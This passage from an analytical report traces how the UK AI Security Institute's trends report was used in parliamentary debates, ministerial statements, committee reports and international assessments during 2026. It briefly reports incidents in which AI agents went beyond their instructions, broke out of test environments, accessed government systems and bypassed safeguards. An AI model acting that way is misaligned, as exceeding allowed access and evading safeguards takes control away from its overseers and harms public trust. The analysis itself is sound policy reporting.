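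The comparison is imperfect because the Lords debates were mostly about superintelligence, on which AISI had published little, while MPs also talked about scams, deepfakes, copyright and children's use of chatbots. Peers also had only about four minutes each on 29 January, and a quotation from a famous scientist needs less explanation than a time horizon. Speeches are also only the public part of policymaking. Lloyd said AISI shared its evidence on the most serious risks with the Home Office and the NCSC, and those discussions could have mattered much more than anything said in the Lords.

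Ministers kept giving the same kind of answer in the following months. In February an MP or peer asked in writing whether Britain's AI regulation was adequate. In a reply published by Parallel Parliament, Narayan said that regulation at the point of use was "complemented by" AISI's work, which had deepened the government's understanding of security risks. He said the government would act "where evidence shows further measures are needed". He did not say what evidence would be enough or mention the report, though it was meant to inform policy and would have been an obvious source to cite.

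In May, an MP told the Commons that relying on voluntary commitments through AISI was insufficient. The minister's answer, reported in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, again began with the rules that apply at the point of use. He added that the government had taken new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under rules on illegal content. The Lords debated a general AI law again on 4 June, when one peer suggested, according to Parallel Parliament, that a committee of both Houses should examine any bill before its formal introduction.

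### Newer figures and real incidents

By the autumn the government had a more recent cyber figure than the report's. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament on 7 September that the length of cyber tasks leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the newest models were well ahead of that trend. He took this from results AISI published in May.

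Doubling every five months means growing 5.3-fold in a year, almost twice the growth at the report's rate. Narayan was right to use the newer estimate, but doing so meant that the report's best-known cyber finding was out of date for official purposes within nine months.

His statement also listed what the government was doing about AI risk:

- £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a team that can respond to incidents involving AI agents
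- Cyber Shield, a long-term national project on AI-enabled cyber defence, which the NCSC is leading
- £210 million to improve the cyber security of public services, and another £90 million over three years for the wider economy
- a bill to make essential services such as health, energy and transport manage cyber threats, including those that AI makes possible

Narayan justified the measures with the May figure and with the summer's incidents, in which AI agents belonging to OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had gone beyond their instructions. The statement doesn't support giving the December report credit for this spending, though the report covered both biology and cyber security. AISI had also been giving the government its results privately for two years, so ministers might have made the same decisions if it had never published a trends report.

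Narayan promised only to consider whether existing cyber security guidance and codes needed strengthening for autonomous AI. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that researchers and lawmakers who met in Parliament the same day asked for much more: licences for advanced AI, safeguards in the cyber security bill and a statutory footing for AISI. At least the demand for a statutory footing predated the report.

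Later that month Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to ask about the government's approach to AI regulation. Narayan (2026) replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", and enclosed an article he had written for the Times. This position was slightly more open than in January, when ministers mostly declined to discuss legislation. In the letter, he didn't explain the change or cite any evidence from AISI.

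Two parliamentary committees also published reports on AI regulation that autumn. The first, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), came out on 14 September. Its summary is about discrimination, privacy and access to redress, with examples such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition in public places. AISI's trends report covers none of these, so the committee had little reason to use its findings. The committee acknowledged that the government had taken important steps on national security risks, but wanted developers to bear more of the responsibility for harm instead of passing it to the organisations that use their models.

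The second committee, Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, was working on the same subjects AISI had tested. It announced its inquiry in *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). At the first hearing, on 13 October, former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said they had left over safety concerns. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then answered questions, including about how they worked with AISI, and AISI gave evidence last.

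In its November report, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called AISI's work "invaluable" but stressed that the institute was not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation, it argued, could not guarantee three things:

- that AISI would see new models before their release
- that companies would disclose incidents
- that anyone would act if AISI and a company disagreed about whether a model was safe

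The third point had hardly come up in the Lords debates. It is perhaps the most important, because a test is of limited use if the company can ignore the result.

The committee did not mention the Trends Report in its summary. It wrote that frontier AI was "advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks", which resembles some of the headlines about AISI's report, but it supported the claim with witnesses' answers to its own questions. Some of its ten gaps match problems AISI had described in December. For example, it asked for stronger safeguards when developers release a model irreversibly, and AISI had raised the same problem with open-weight models. But many others had also made this point, so the committee may have got it elsewhere.

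The summer's incidents seem to have influenced the committee more than any trend line. It wrote that AI agents had broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards, and that this had damaged public trust. By November the committee could list cases of models behaving in unintended ways, whereas in January Hunt had needed AISI's authority to persuade peers that this might happen.

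### International use

The UK government had said the report would give decision makers "across the world" the clearest data yet on what advanced AI could do. On 3 February 2026, a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published a competing assessment, the second *International AI Safety Report*. Tarassenko told the Lords the same day that 100 experts from 30 countries had guided it, and that one of its key findings was that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated.

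Tarassenko used that finding to ask for an expert commission, which AISI and the Alan Turing Institute would convene jointly. He could have made much the same case from AISI's own report, which was less than two months old. But the international report was newer and far more countries backed it, so it probably better suited a politician who wanted to show that concern about AI was widespread. Leong replied with the muddled answer about 30 tests.

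The two reports agree that AI is advancing quickly, but this doesn't show that Bengio's group relied on AISI's figures. *The release of the International AI Safety Report 2026*, by the British technology trade body techUK, clearly links the two by recommending AISI's report to readers who want "detail from a UK perspective". It gives the publication date of AISI's report as 18 December 2024, a year too early, which could lead readers to think that the figures described models from 2024. This is presumably a typing error, since techUK had summarised the report when it came out. The recommendation is a citation, but it mentions no particular finding and comes from a British organisation, so it is weak evidence of the report's influence abroad.

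In Lords discussions of the AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, ministers did not use the report to promote Britain's role there. Leong said on 8 January that Britain was working with India to prepare for the summit. He then described AISI's leadership of an international network for measuring and evaluating advanced AI, but did not mention the two years of measurements AISI had just published. Lloyd said on 29 January that AISI had coordinated the network since December and that its ten members included the United States, the European Union, Canada and Kenya.

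AISI's methods could plausibly spread through the network, because its purpose is to improve the science of testing AI. But the report would be only a small part of what AISI could offer the network's members, since it left out the models' names and the details of the most sensitive tests. If another country's institute adopts AISI's way of grading cyber tasks, for example, that alone wouldn't show that the Trends Report had influenced it, because the institute may have learned the method from AISI's open-source testing framework or its staff.
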